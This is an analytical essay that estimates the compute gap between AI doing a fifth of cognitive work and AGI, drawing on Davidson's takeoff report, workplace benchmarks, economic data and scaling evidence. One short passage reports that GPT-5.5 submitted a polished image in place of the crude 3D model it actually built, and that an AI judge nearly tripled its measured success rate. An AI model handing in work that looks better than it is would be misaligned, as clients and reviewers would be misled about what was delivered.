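All four limits depend on the assumption that the AI of late 2026 cannot yet readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks. If it can, the second premise is false for these runs, and subtracting their effective compute from the AGI requirement gives a lower limit on the full gap instead of an upper one.

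Suppose that AGI needs exactly 10³⁶ effective FLOP, that AI passed the 20% milestone at 10²⁹, and that the best run so far used 5 × 10³⁰. The remaining distance to AGI is 5.3 OOMs, but the gap is 7. A forecaster who took 5.3 as an upper limit would underestimate the gap by a factor of 50. The mistake is easy to make because the arithmetic is the same whether or not AI has already passed the milestone, and only a judgement about what AI can do in the economy can settle whether it has.

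The older limits would remain valid even after AI passed the milestone. The 2022 figure of 11.5 OOMs holds as long as the AI of 2022 fell short of 20%. The tightest safe limit comes from the most powerful system that clearly had not reached the milestone. For example, if everyone agreed that a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 had fallen short, four years of sixfold annual gains would make that run worth about 6 × 10²⁸ 2020-FLOP. The gap would then have to be under 7.2 OOMs, even if AI reached 20% the following year.

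### Why cheaper AGI means a narrower gap

If AGI takes little compute to train, the gap cannot be wide. Suppose AGI needed only 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP. A gap of 8 OOMs would then put the 20% milestone at 10²², which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 could not do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore gives different best guesses for different requirements. The table compares them with the limits implied by the largest training run of 2022 and by his judgement that 10²⁷ would not be enough.

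| AGI requirement (2020-FLOP) | Limit from 3 × 10²⁴ | Limit from 10²⁷ | Davidson's best guess | Implied starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 5.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | 10²⁷–10²⁸ |
| 10³⁶ | 11.5 OOMs | 9 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 10³² |
| 10³⁸ | 13.5 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 5–6 OOMs | 10³²–10³³ |

If the training requirement for AGI is 10³⁰, the limit tightly constrains Davidson's guess. He says he would also accept a somewhat lower starting point in that case, because if AGI needs so little compute, AI that can do a fifth of the work probably needs less than he had thought too. At 10³⁸ or more, the limit is too loose to matter. His guess is higher there because AGI that needs so much compute probably has to learn from tasks with very long horizons, while AI trained on short ones could still do plenty of valuable work.

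Between the top and bottom rows, the requirement rises by 8 OOMs. The gap widens by only about 3 OOMs, because the starting point rises by the other 5. The gap widens faster at higher requirements. Davidson's guess of the gap rises by 1 to 2 OOMs as the requirement goes from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶, and by another 1 to 2 as it goes from 10³⁶ to 10³⁸.

The same dependence affects his simulations, which draw many random combinations of AGI requirement and gap. Low requirements rule out large gaps, which lowers the median gap in the sample from 4 OOMs to about 3.3.

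Evidence from 2026 would change that sample at both ends. If algorithmic efficiency has grown sixfold a year, even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to more than 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, and no such run has produced AGI. If it has grown threefold a year, GPT-6 Astra's run falls just short of 10³⁰. The scenarios in which AGI needs the least compute have therefore become much less likely, and because their gaps are narrow, this raises the median gap. But if AI still can't do 20% of cognitive tasks, many scenarios that combine a moderate compute requirement with a wide gap have become impossible, because they imply that AI would already have reached 20%. Removing them lowers the median.

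## How close AI is to a fifth of cognitive work

The largest training runs of 2026 set either an upper or a lower limit on the gap, depending on whether AI can already readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. This question was easy to answer in 2022, when Davidson wrote in the *Takeoff speeds report* that AI was not close. The market valuations he cites, of $10 billion to $100 billion, correspond to 0.02% to 0.2% of cognitive tasks. By late 2026 it had become hard to answer, because tests of AI on realistic paid work give success rates from about 10% to 85%, depending mostly on what work they include and what counts as a pass.

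### The starting point as it looked in 2022

Davidson put the starting point above 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP and probably above 10²⁸. He had extrapolated AI's economic value, assuming that each doubling of value takes one OOM of training compute, and got a figure above 3 × 10²⁸. But he counted only physical operations, and algorithms were improving at the same time. If software efficiency doubled once a year, each two-year doubling of value took about 1.6 OOMs of effective compute. The 4.3 doublings from 1% to 20% would then bring the figure to about 2.5 × 10³¹ 2020-FLOP. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that including software would raise his figure.

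Davidson's list of evidence describes current AI capabilities as a weak bound on the gap from below. This is easy to misread, because evidence that AI falls short of 20% sets a minimum for the starting point, which limits how large the gap can be. Current capabilities could set a minimum for the gap only if AI had already passed 20%. Davidson gave current capabilities a weight of three out of five and the AGI training requirement a weight of five.

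### Ratings of single pieces of work

The broadest sample of paid work comes from Mertens and colleagues. They started with 18,786 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue and had GPT-4 select those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. It selected 62.6%, and the published results cover 6,648 tasks. Another model wrote short examples of each task with all the necessary information, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words each.

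People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without changes, an 8 meant it matched the quality of an average worker, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 therefore cuts the pass rate by more than half.

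These averages include many old and small models. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models had reached a success rate of just over 70% at the lowest pass mark. Failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so on that trend the best models would reach nearly 80% by the end of 2026. But a high average does not make AI reliable on any given task. During the study, the best models could be expected to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

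Weighting the results by pay would probably lower them, because success rates were lower in some well-paid fields. At the lowest pass mark, success was 49.8% in legal work, 55.6% in computing and mathematics and 56% in management, which are mostly well paid, compared with 64.8% in food preparation and 69% in installation and repair. The last two figures cover only the written parts of those jobs. A model can draft a good maintenance report without finding the fault or deciding how to fix it, both of which Davidson counts as cognitive work.

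*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, sets a more demanding test. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Workers in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, often with spreadsheets, drawings or other files attached. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

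In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes newer models, but the leaderboard's ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional.

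The 84.9% is how often graders liked the model's work at least as much as a professional's, not the share of this work that AI can do. A model whose work was exactly as good as a professional's would score at least 50%. The score doesn't measure how bad the model's work is in the other 15% of comparisons, which could matter more to an employer than the average. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

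Both studies gave models the context that workers usually have to find themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Their study also left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that improve on such benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

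### Complete projects

GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of comparisons in GDPval, can complete only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index tests AI agents on commissions that freelancers have already carried out, such as 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers count that work as a success only if it is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

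When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score as of mid-2026. Part of the rise is due to a better test setup. Each model now runs in its own developer's coding agent, a second agent criticises its work, and the budget has risen from $30 to $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best score may be out of date.

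The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and many of its projects involve visual design, which is a small part of the world's paid work. It therefore probably understates how much cognitive work AI can do in general. Scale Labs also excluded projects that require dealing directly with a client, which biases the results in AI's favor.

A success rate for whole projects also differs from Davidson's measure, which counts the smallest subtasks. Suppose a project has ten subtasks, an agent succeeds or fails at each independently, and a single failure ruins the project. An agent that succeeds at 83% of subtasks would then complete about 16% of projects (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16), and the original 2.5% would correspond to succeeding at 69% of subtasks. On these assumptions, Fable 5's score would be compatible with the high scores in the other two studies.

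But these assumptions are probably too favorable. If failures accumulated in this way, agents would do worse on longer projects, and the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Agents can produce some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. They seem to lack particular skills, so they fail at even short projects that require them.

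In newer tests of professional work, too, models do worse when they must complete the whole task. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best model passes 45.9% of tasks but scores 77.4%, apparently because the score gives credit for partial success. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 tax assignments and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. The best model passes 10.8% of the time. That standard may be right for tax work, since one serious mistake in a return can cost more than automating it saved.

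Someone also has to check the AI's work for mistakes. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of human reviewers, GPT-5.5's measured success rate was 17.9%, almost three times the true figure. For one commission, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. As long as AI can't check such work reliably, people have to, and the time they spend reduces what an employer gains from automation.

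A task counts towards the 20% only if handing it to AI would be profitable, and at these success rates it might not be. The average project in the index cost about $630. If the projects Fable 5 can complete are worth as much as the others, trying it on every project would save 15.8% of that, or about $100 a project, but running it could cost up to $150 a project. At $150, a client would lose money unless they could tell beforehand which projects were likely to succeed. This is sometimes possible, since most successes in early results involved audio, image generation, report writing or data retrieval.

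### Revenue, use and jobs

Economic data avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they measure how much work people have actually given to AI, while the definition counts all the work they could give it. Davidson used AI's economic value because he had no better measure. By his rule that this value doubles with each OOM, the roughly 300-fold growth in the largest training run since 2022 should have multiplied it by 5.6. If the value started at 1%, his generous figure, AI would now be able to do 5.6% of cognitive tasks. If it started at $50 billion, or 0.1%, AI would be able to do less than 1%.

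Revenue is a poor guide to automation because AI is usually much cheaper than the people it could replace. If an agent does a $630 project for $50, the developer's revenue rises by $50, but the task counts for $630 in Davidson's measure. Revenue would understate automation almost 13-fold. It can also overstate automation, since many people pay for AI to help with homework, entertainment or other things that nobody was paid to do.

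Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, AI was giving users in the United States $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid for it. US workers earn very roughly $15 trillion a year, so the benefit was equal to about 1% of their pay. This figure has little to do with the wages of people whom AI could replace, and it leaves out the gains to businesses, but it suggests that the value people were getting from AI was still far from a fifth of all labour income. Generative AI had meanwhile reached about 53% of the population, so a great many people were using it, but only for a small part of their work.

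The effect on jobs also looks small. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of US employment. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, but it leaves out any hiring they avoided by using AI.

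Freelance work is more informative, because a client can switch to AI without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed almost 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' education, experience and ratings, and more to price.

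The 7% fall over more than three years is better treated as a rough minimum for this one market than as an estimate of what AI could take over. It is a net change, so any demand that AI created would hide some of the work it replaced. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients may also not have known what AI could do, or not have trusted it. Still, such a small fall is surprising if AI could readily do a large part of this exposed work.

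### From a test score to a share of pay

None of these numbers is a share of paid cognitive work, but the results of Mertens and colleagues can be turned into one with a few assumptions. The share is the product of four quantities:

1. the share of all cognitive pay that goes to tasks with a useful text component
2. the part of those tasks that is text
3. the human time that AI would save on the text part, after people have checked its work and redone the failures
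4. the share of this work for which organisations could profitably supply the context and change their workflows within a year.

For the first quantity, 62.6% of tasks in the catalogue passed the initial screening. Using this share of tasks as a share of pay assumes that these tasks pay as much as the rest. The total includes the cognitive part of physical jobs, as Davidson's definition requires, but none of that part is counted as work AI can do.

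The third quantity depends on how often the AI fails and how long its work takes to check. If it fails a fraction q of the time, and checking takes a fraction c of the time the task would take a person, then

time saved = 1 − q − c.

In GDPval, experts needed over an hour to compare two pieces of work for tasks that take seven hours on average, which suggests that c is about 15%. If the earlier trend has continued, the best models would pass nearly 80% of the time at the lowest standard by late 2026. In the original data, success rates were about 10 percentage points lower at the standard of an average worker, so 70% is a reasonable guess for that standard. The time saved is then 1 − 0.30 − 0.15, or 55%.

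No study measures the second and fourth quantities, so the table shows three sets of assumptions.

| Quantity | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for tasks with a useful text component | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Part of those tasks that is text | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Human time saved on that part | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Work that organisations could hand over within a year | 25% | 50% | 80% |
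| Share of cognitive work | 3% | 12% | 33% |

The milestone falls between the middle and generous results, but the generous assumptions are hard to believe. Even with the 60% success rate of mid-2024, they give 23%, which would mean AI passed the milestone more than a year before the Remote Labor Index launched with a best score of 2.5%. The cautious result seems too low, because it ignores what AI can do with code, images and ordinary office software. Mertens and colleagues tested only short written answers, and much of the progress since then has been in agents that work with files and programs.

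Improving AI's written answers cannot alone raise the share from 12% to 20%. Under the middle assumptions, even AI that never failed would reach only 19%, because people would still spend 15% of the time checking its work. To reach 20%, AI has to take on tasks beyond writing, find its own context, or become reliable enough for people to stop checking most of its work. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. AI could reach those rates without passing the 20% milestone, or pass it earlier through abilities that their study does not test.

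### Where this puts the starting point

AI in late 2026 is probably near the 20% milestone but somewhat short of it, though the evidence doesn't rule out that it has already passed. AI gets its high scores on tests that fully describe the task and supply the files, while agents that have to deliver a finished project still fail most of the time. Economic data suggest a much lower figure, but because adoption is slow, they would look similar for some time after AI passed the milestone.

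The effective compute of the leading training runs is between 7 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10³¹ 2020-FLOP, depending on the size of the run and the rate of algorithmic progress. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2 × 10³⁰. If AI could do exactly 20% of cognitive tasks now, that would be the best estimate of where the gap starts. If AI needs another year or two to reach 20%, and effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year as it did from 2020 to 2025, the estimate rises to between 2 × 10³¹ and 2 × 10³².

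A starting point of about 10³¹ is therefore a reasonable central guess, though anything from 10²⁹ to 10³³ is possible. That is well above the minimum of 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ that Davidson suggested in 2022, and an OOM below the 10³² in his main scenario. If AGI needs 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, the gap would be about 5 OOMs instead of 4. Better tests of AI in the workplace would narrow the range by perhaps an OOM or two. They would not show whether to assume that algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year, which moves the starting point by another 1.8 OOMs.

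## How fast ability grows with compute in a single field

A starting point of about 10³¹ 2020-FLOP gives a gap only when a forecaster also knows what AGI requires, and the usual figure of 10³⁶ comes from uncertain biological comparisons. Another approach is to estimate the distance directly. A forecaster picks one field, works out how much extra effective compute takes AI from weak to top human performance, and uses the answer as a guide to the gap:

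OOMs to cross the field = (top human ability − weak human ability) / ability gained per OOM.

If weak performers scored 20 on some test, the best scored 80, and each OOM of compute added 15 points, AI would need 4 OOMs to go from weak performance to the best. Davidson made this kind of estimate for language and for the board game Go, and got very different results.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 took about 100 times as many operations to train as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, and Davidson assumed that better algorithms were worth another factor of 3. Together these make a factor of 300, or about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute.

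He thought the improvement was large. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives his "extremely rough sense" that once AI could readily perform 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it perform all of them, for a total of 5 OOMs. He then cut the figure to 4 because the same improvement would have taken less compute with the later correction to the split between model size and training data.

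Davidson also looked at published results on large collections of tests, where about 2 OOMs of training compute raised scores by 10% to 40%. He considered this broadly consistent with his guess. If these are percentage points, though, going from 20% to 100% would take 4 OOMs at the fastest rate and 16 at the slowest, so only the fastest results support his guess. But he also worried that people might not notice differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 may have been bigger than it looked, in which case fewer such steps would be enough.

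Later data suggest that two steps are too few. Mertens and colleagues measured how often AI fails at written work. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, each halving of that failure rate took between 2.3 and 2.9 OOMs, about the same as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Going from the 60% success rate of mid-2024 to 95% takes three halvings, or roughly 7 to 9 OOMs. A success rate is not the same as the share of tasks AI can readily perform, and the trend may not continue, but Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs for language now looks low.

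### Crossing the human range in Go

Go players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. Davidson put the difference between an intermediate amateur and the best player in the world at about 2,800 points. He estimated from charts in the paper on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by Google DeepMind, that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points.

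AI needs 4 doublings of compute to cross the whole 2,800-point range if each doubling adds 700 points, and about 9 if each adds 300. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so crossing the range takes 1.2 to 2.8 OOMs, which Davidson rounds to 1 to 3.

However, the gap concerns paid work, and almost nobody pays an intermediate amateur to play Go. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation from a rating of 2,400, a little below professional level, to the world's best at 3,800. Gaining those 1,400 points takes 2 to 5 doublings of compute, or about 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. He summarised the Go evidence as about 1 OOM.

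The true rate may have been higher. One version of AlphaGo Zero rose from a rating of 2,400 to 4,000 between the 15th and 40th hours of training, which is more than 1,100 points per doubling. But a single run can overstate the rate of progress, partly because developers change the training settings during it. The final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

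All these rates describe a method that already worked. Computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level in Go (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and about 49 years in chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). AlphaGo Zero covered the top of the range in 25 hours because researchers had found a good way to train it. If AI still lacks a good method for some kinds of work, the Go calculation greatly understates how much compute that work would take with 2020 algorithms.

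### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

Elo points exist only for games and a few other contests. Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) uses a unit that applies to any profession, the standard deviation (SD) of ability among its members. He estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 SDs and also lets developers run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

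In a profession of 2 million people whose abilities follow a normal distribution, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th. Five SDs above the median is just beyond the best person in the field. If AI gains 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, it would go from the median to the top in 4.2 OOMs. Greenblatt also offers a simpler rule that each OOM improves AI's rank 20-fold. Going from millionth place to first would then take 4.6 OOMs, though he trusts this rule only within the top quarter of a profession.

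His main evidence is exam results. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and by 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam. The average gain over the five exams he lists is 1.2 SDs. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which would make the gain 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. At 0.8 SDs per OOM, going from the median to the top would take about 6 OOMs.

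OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about 1 SD at each step in both competitive programming and a mathematics competition. Each step used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning was then a small part of training, so these results can't confirm a rate of 1 SD per tenfold increase in total training compute.

Greenblatt says his estimate of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute has "huge error bars". AlphaGo Zero's progress suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and comparisons of human brain sizes suggest a similar or higher rate, which raised his estimate somewhat. He was mainly interested in what happens after AI matches the best human researchers, so applying the estimate to weaker systems extends it beyond its purpose.

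### Benchmark scores with people on the scale

Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale covers many more tests. To find how scores rise with compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where each generation was trained with a single recipe. An OOM of training compute added 0.39 units on average, and between 0.28 and 0.46 depending on the generation. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at the average rate they are 2.7 OOMs of effective compute apart.

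General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the scale by treating each group as a model. On technical and scientific tests, average people score 0.55, educated people working outside their own field 1.54, experts in the field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Dividing the differences between these scores by the Llama rates converts them into compute.

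| Range | Units | OOMs at the average rate | OOMs across the three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated non-specialist to expert | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.2–3.6 |
| Average person to expert | 1.99 | 5.1 | 4.3–7.2 |
| Expert to top performer | 1.99 | 5.1 | 4.3–7.2 |
| Average person to top performer | 3.98 | 10.3 | 8.6–14.4 |

The dates at which AI passed these levels imply a narrower range. The lab estimates that leading models overtook average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year between those dates, it rose by 2.5 OOMs, half the figure in the table. The Llama models lacked the reasoning training that later raised scores so much, which probably explains part of the difference.

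The last two rows are the least reliable. Most groups of people have only two to four scores. The top performers have two, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a top player on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The lab also refitted the scale, which moved GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.81, so its units don't exactly match those of the Llama rates.

Ho and colleagues also found that scores predict the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By their formula, each OOM of effective compute makes the longest task AI can complete about 4.2 times as long. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a similar figure. If AI in some field could do day-long tasks at the 20% milestone and needed to manage year-long projects to count as AGI, the gap would be 3.4 to 3.9 OOMs at these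 rates.

Such conversions assume that a unit of ability takes the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do. Unequal steps matter less if researchers know how much compute AI used when it passed each level, because they can then subtract one amount from the other without using the scale's units. They matter a great deal for levels that AI has not yet reached, including AGI and the level of top performers on this scale.

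### Whether one field can stand in for all work

The expert reviewer who objected to Davidson's treatment of algorithms also thought that evidence from single fields measures the wrong thing, because the gap depends on differences between tasks. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that AI has already gone from beginner to superhuman in some fields while barely starting on others. The time AI took to make that progress in one field is little help in estimating how far apart the fields are.

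The reviewer thought that estimating the gap from a single field could give a figure that is too high or too low. It could be too high because the human range in a field can be much wider than the range people get paid for, as in Go, where only the very best make a living. Differences in practice and motivation widen the human range further. But a single field also leaves out how much more compute some kinds of work need than others, so the actual gap could be far wider than the estimate.

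Davidson accepts the second point in the *Takeoff speeds report* and uses it to defend the evidence as a low-end estimate. He argues that crossing the human range in one field must be easier than crossing it in every field that matters economically. He thinks the Go figure is therefore a serious underestimate but the language figure only a mild one, since most cognitive tasks are not so different from language tasks. He starts from about 4 OOMs for language and 1 for Go, and arrives at a soft minimum of 4 and a tentative best guess of 5, with a weight of three out of five. He says he trusts the Go comparison more because it refers to measured human ability, but his conclusion follows the language estimate almost entirely.

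A field's compute range is a valid minimum for the gap only if AI starts doing useful work in that field after reaching the 20% milestone. Suppose AI reaches the milestone at 10³¹ 2020-FLOP, starts doing useful engineering design at 10³² and matches professional designers at 10³⁵. The gap must then be at least 4 OOMs, so the 3 OOMs for design are a valid minimum. Go's range sets no minimum, because AI beat the best human players years before it came close to doing a fifth of cognitive work. Its 1 to 3 OOMs only illustrate how quickly ability might grow with compute in a later field.

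The reviewer's point about paid work also lowers the other estimates. AGI has to match a human professional, and the best of 2 million people is a much higher standard. Going from 2 SDs below the median of a profession to the median would take 1.7 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate and 2.5 at the slower rate from the exams. On the benchmark scale, going from educated non-specialist to expert takes 2.6 OOMs. A field that AI enters only after the 20% milestone might therefore add 2 or 3 OOMs, a more defensible minimum than Davidson's 4.

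His estimate for language is higher partly because language covers many kinds of work, from translating a menu to drafting a merger agreement. The estimate therefore already includes some of the differences between fields that a single-field estimate is supposed to leave out. This makes it more relevant to the gap than the Go result, but a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for those differences would count some of them twice.

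## How much more compute some kinds of task need than others

Estimates from a single field leave out how much more compute some kinds of work need than others. The expert reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore wanted comparisons between kinds of task to count for a lot more than they did. Davidson gives these comparisons a weight of four out of five, and progress within a single field three. He thinks the comparisons suggest a gap of more than 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with 5 as a best guess and 8 as plausible.

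### What makes a task easier for AI

A task can be hard for AI because it is hard for everyone, or because it depends on something that people do well and machines do badly. If only general difficulty mattered, AI would not have beaten the world chess champion more than 20 years before any program could write a decent letter, which is a much simpler task for people.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons for such differences, many of which concern what a model can learn from. Language models have a head start on work that resembles their training text, such as summarising a report. They also learn quickly when there are many human demonstrations or ratings, such as the millions of pages that translators have published. Few people write down how they calmed an angry client. Some skills need practice in a simulator, and the model then has to cope with every difference between the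 simulator and the real world.

Tasks also need less compute if their answers are easier to check than to find. A computer can test a program automatically, so developers can generate practically unlimited practice problems for reinforcement learning. A finished model can also write several versions of a program and keep one that works. Nobody can check a business strategy this way, because the results take years to arrive and depend on many other things.

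Tasks also differ in how reliable an AI must be to do them. An AI that is right 99% of the time may be good enough to write emails, where a clumsy sentence wastes a minute of somebody's time. Mistakes in driving can kill, so an AI that drives must handle situations so rare that they hardly appear in its training data.

AI can memorise enormous amounts of information, and it doesn't sleep or get bored. These advantages reduce the skill it needs to match a person. A model that knows the whole tax code and reads page 900 as carefully as page 1 might match an accountant who has better judgement. Developers also design special training methods for some tasks and ignore others, so a task's difficulty for AI depends partly on whether they have chosen to work on it.

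These advantages often occur together. Programming has plentiful examples and automatic tests, and programmers can fix many errors before anyone uses the software. Managing a team leaves few written records, can't be tested automatically and gives slow feedback. When the same tasks are hard for several reasons, the spread between the easiest and hardest work is wider than any one of them would make it.

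### Benchmarks for language models

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) provides the most direct estimate of how much compute needs vary between kinds of task. Lukas Finnveden predicted how larger versions of GPT-3 would score on existing tests, using results OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes on 11 categories of benchmark, including translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and common sense. He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant random guessing and 100% the best achievable result. He then related each category's score to the models' loss, and used scaling laws to work out how much compute lowering the loss further would take.

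Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates, partly because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. There were three exceptions. On arithmetic and unscrambling letters, performance didn't improve among small models, then rose very fast among larger ones. On ANLI, which asks whether a statement is consistent with a description, even GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. People had written the ANLI questions over three rounds specifically to fool language models.

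Nobody could tell from eight models where the curves would flatten, so Finnveden extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-curves. Davidson read off the compute at which each benchmark would pass 90%. The first would get there about 4 OOMs before the last on the straight lines, and about 5 OOMs before it on the S-curves. He then made four adjustments:

1. Both versions leave out ANLI, the hardest benchmark, so the true spread is wider. He gave no figure for this.
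2. Both include a text-completion test that closely resembles what GPT-3 was trained to do. Without it, the spread falls to about 4 OOMs.
3. Finnveden's scaling laws predate the correction to the split between model size and training data, so Davidson cut the spread to about 3 OOMs.
4. Real work is more varied than a set of language tests chosen to be about equally hard. He tentatively added 2 OOMs, which made 5.

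The 3 OOMs are based on rather noisy data, but the final 2, which make up two-fifths of the estimate, are a guess.

Later models allow a partial check. Finnveden (2023) added PaLM to the graphs in 2022 and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 a year later. GPT-4's average was on the trend, but OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions and worse on working out what a pronoun refers to and on reading comprehension that involves arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested the same general approach on past data and similarly found that compute predicted the average over many benchmarks moderately well and individual tasks less well. The weaker predictions for individual tasks matter for the gap because the spread depends on when each benchmark passes 90%, which can't be worked out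 from the average.

The updated graphs also show how much the choice of 90% matters. Finnveden estimated in 2023 that average scores would reach 90% with about ten times more compute and 95% with about a thousand times more. Going from 90% to 95% would thus take another 2 OOMs, almost as much as the spread between benchmarks after Davidson's correction for scaling laws.

Models have since passed 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). But they used new training methods and reasoning as well as more compute, so these scores don't show whether the spread for GPT-3's successors would have been 3 OOMs or 5.

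Finnveden's prediction about what such scores would mean for the economy has held up better. In 2020 he expected near-perfect results on his benchmarks to be more than enough to automate customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming, although adoption might take years. He thought they would probably not be enough to automate most economic activity. AI now does very well on tests of this kind but can probably still do slightly less than a fifth of cognitive work. If so, even the hardest of these benchmarks may need less compute than the 20% milestone. Their spread would then show how much the compute needed can vary between tasks, but it wouldn't set a minimum for the gap between 20% and AGI.

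### A game and a language model

Davidson also compares two systems of similar size. GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 20,000 times as much, or slightly over 4 OOMs.

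Part of the difference comes from delayed feedback. A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every word, while a StarCraft player makes thousands of decisions before winning or losing. AlphaStar's developers also trained a league of players against one another, and its data were noisier than text. Davidson thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning generally need several OOMs more compute than language models of the same size, though he left others to check this on more examples. If language models can do some valuable tasks but others require AlphaStar-like systems of the same size, the gap is more than 4 OOMs.

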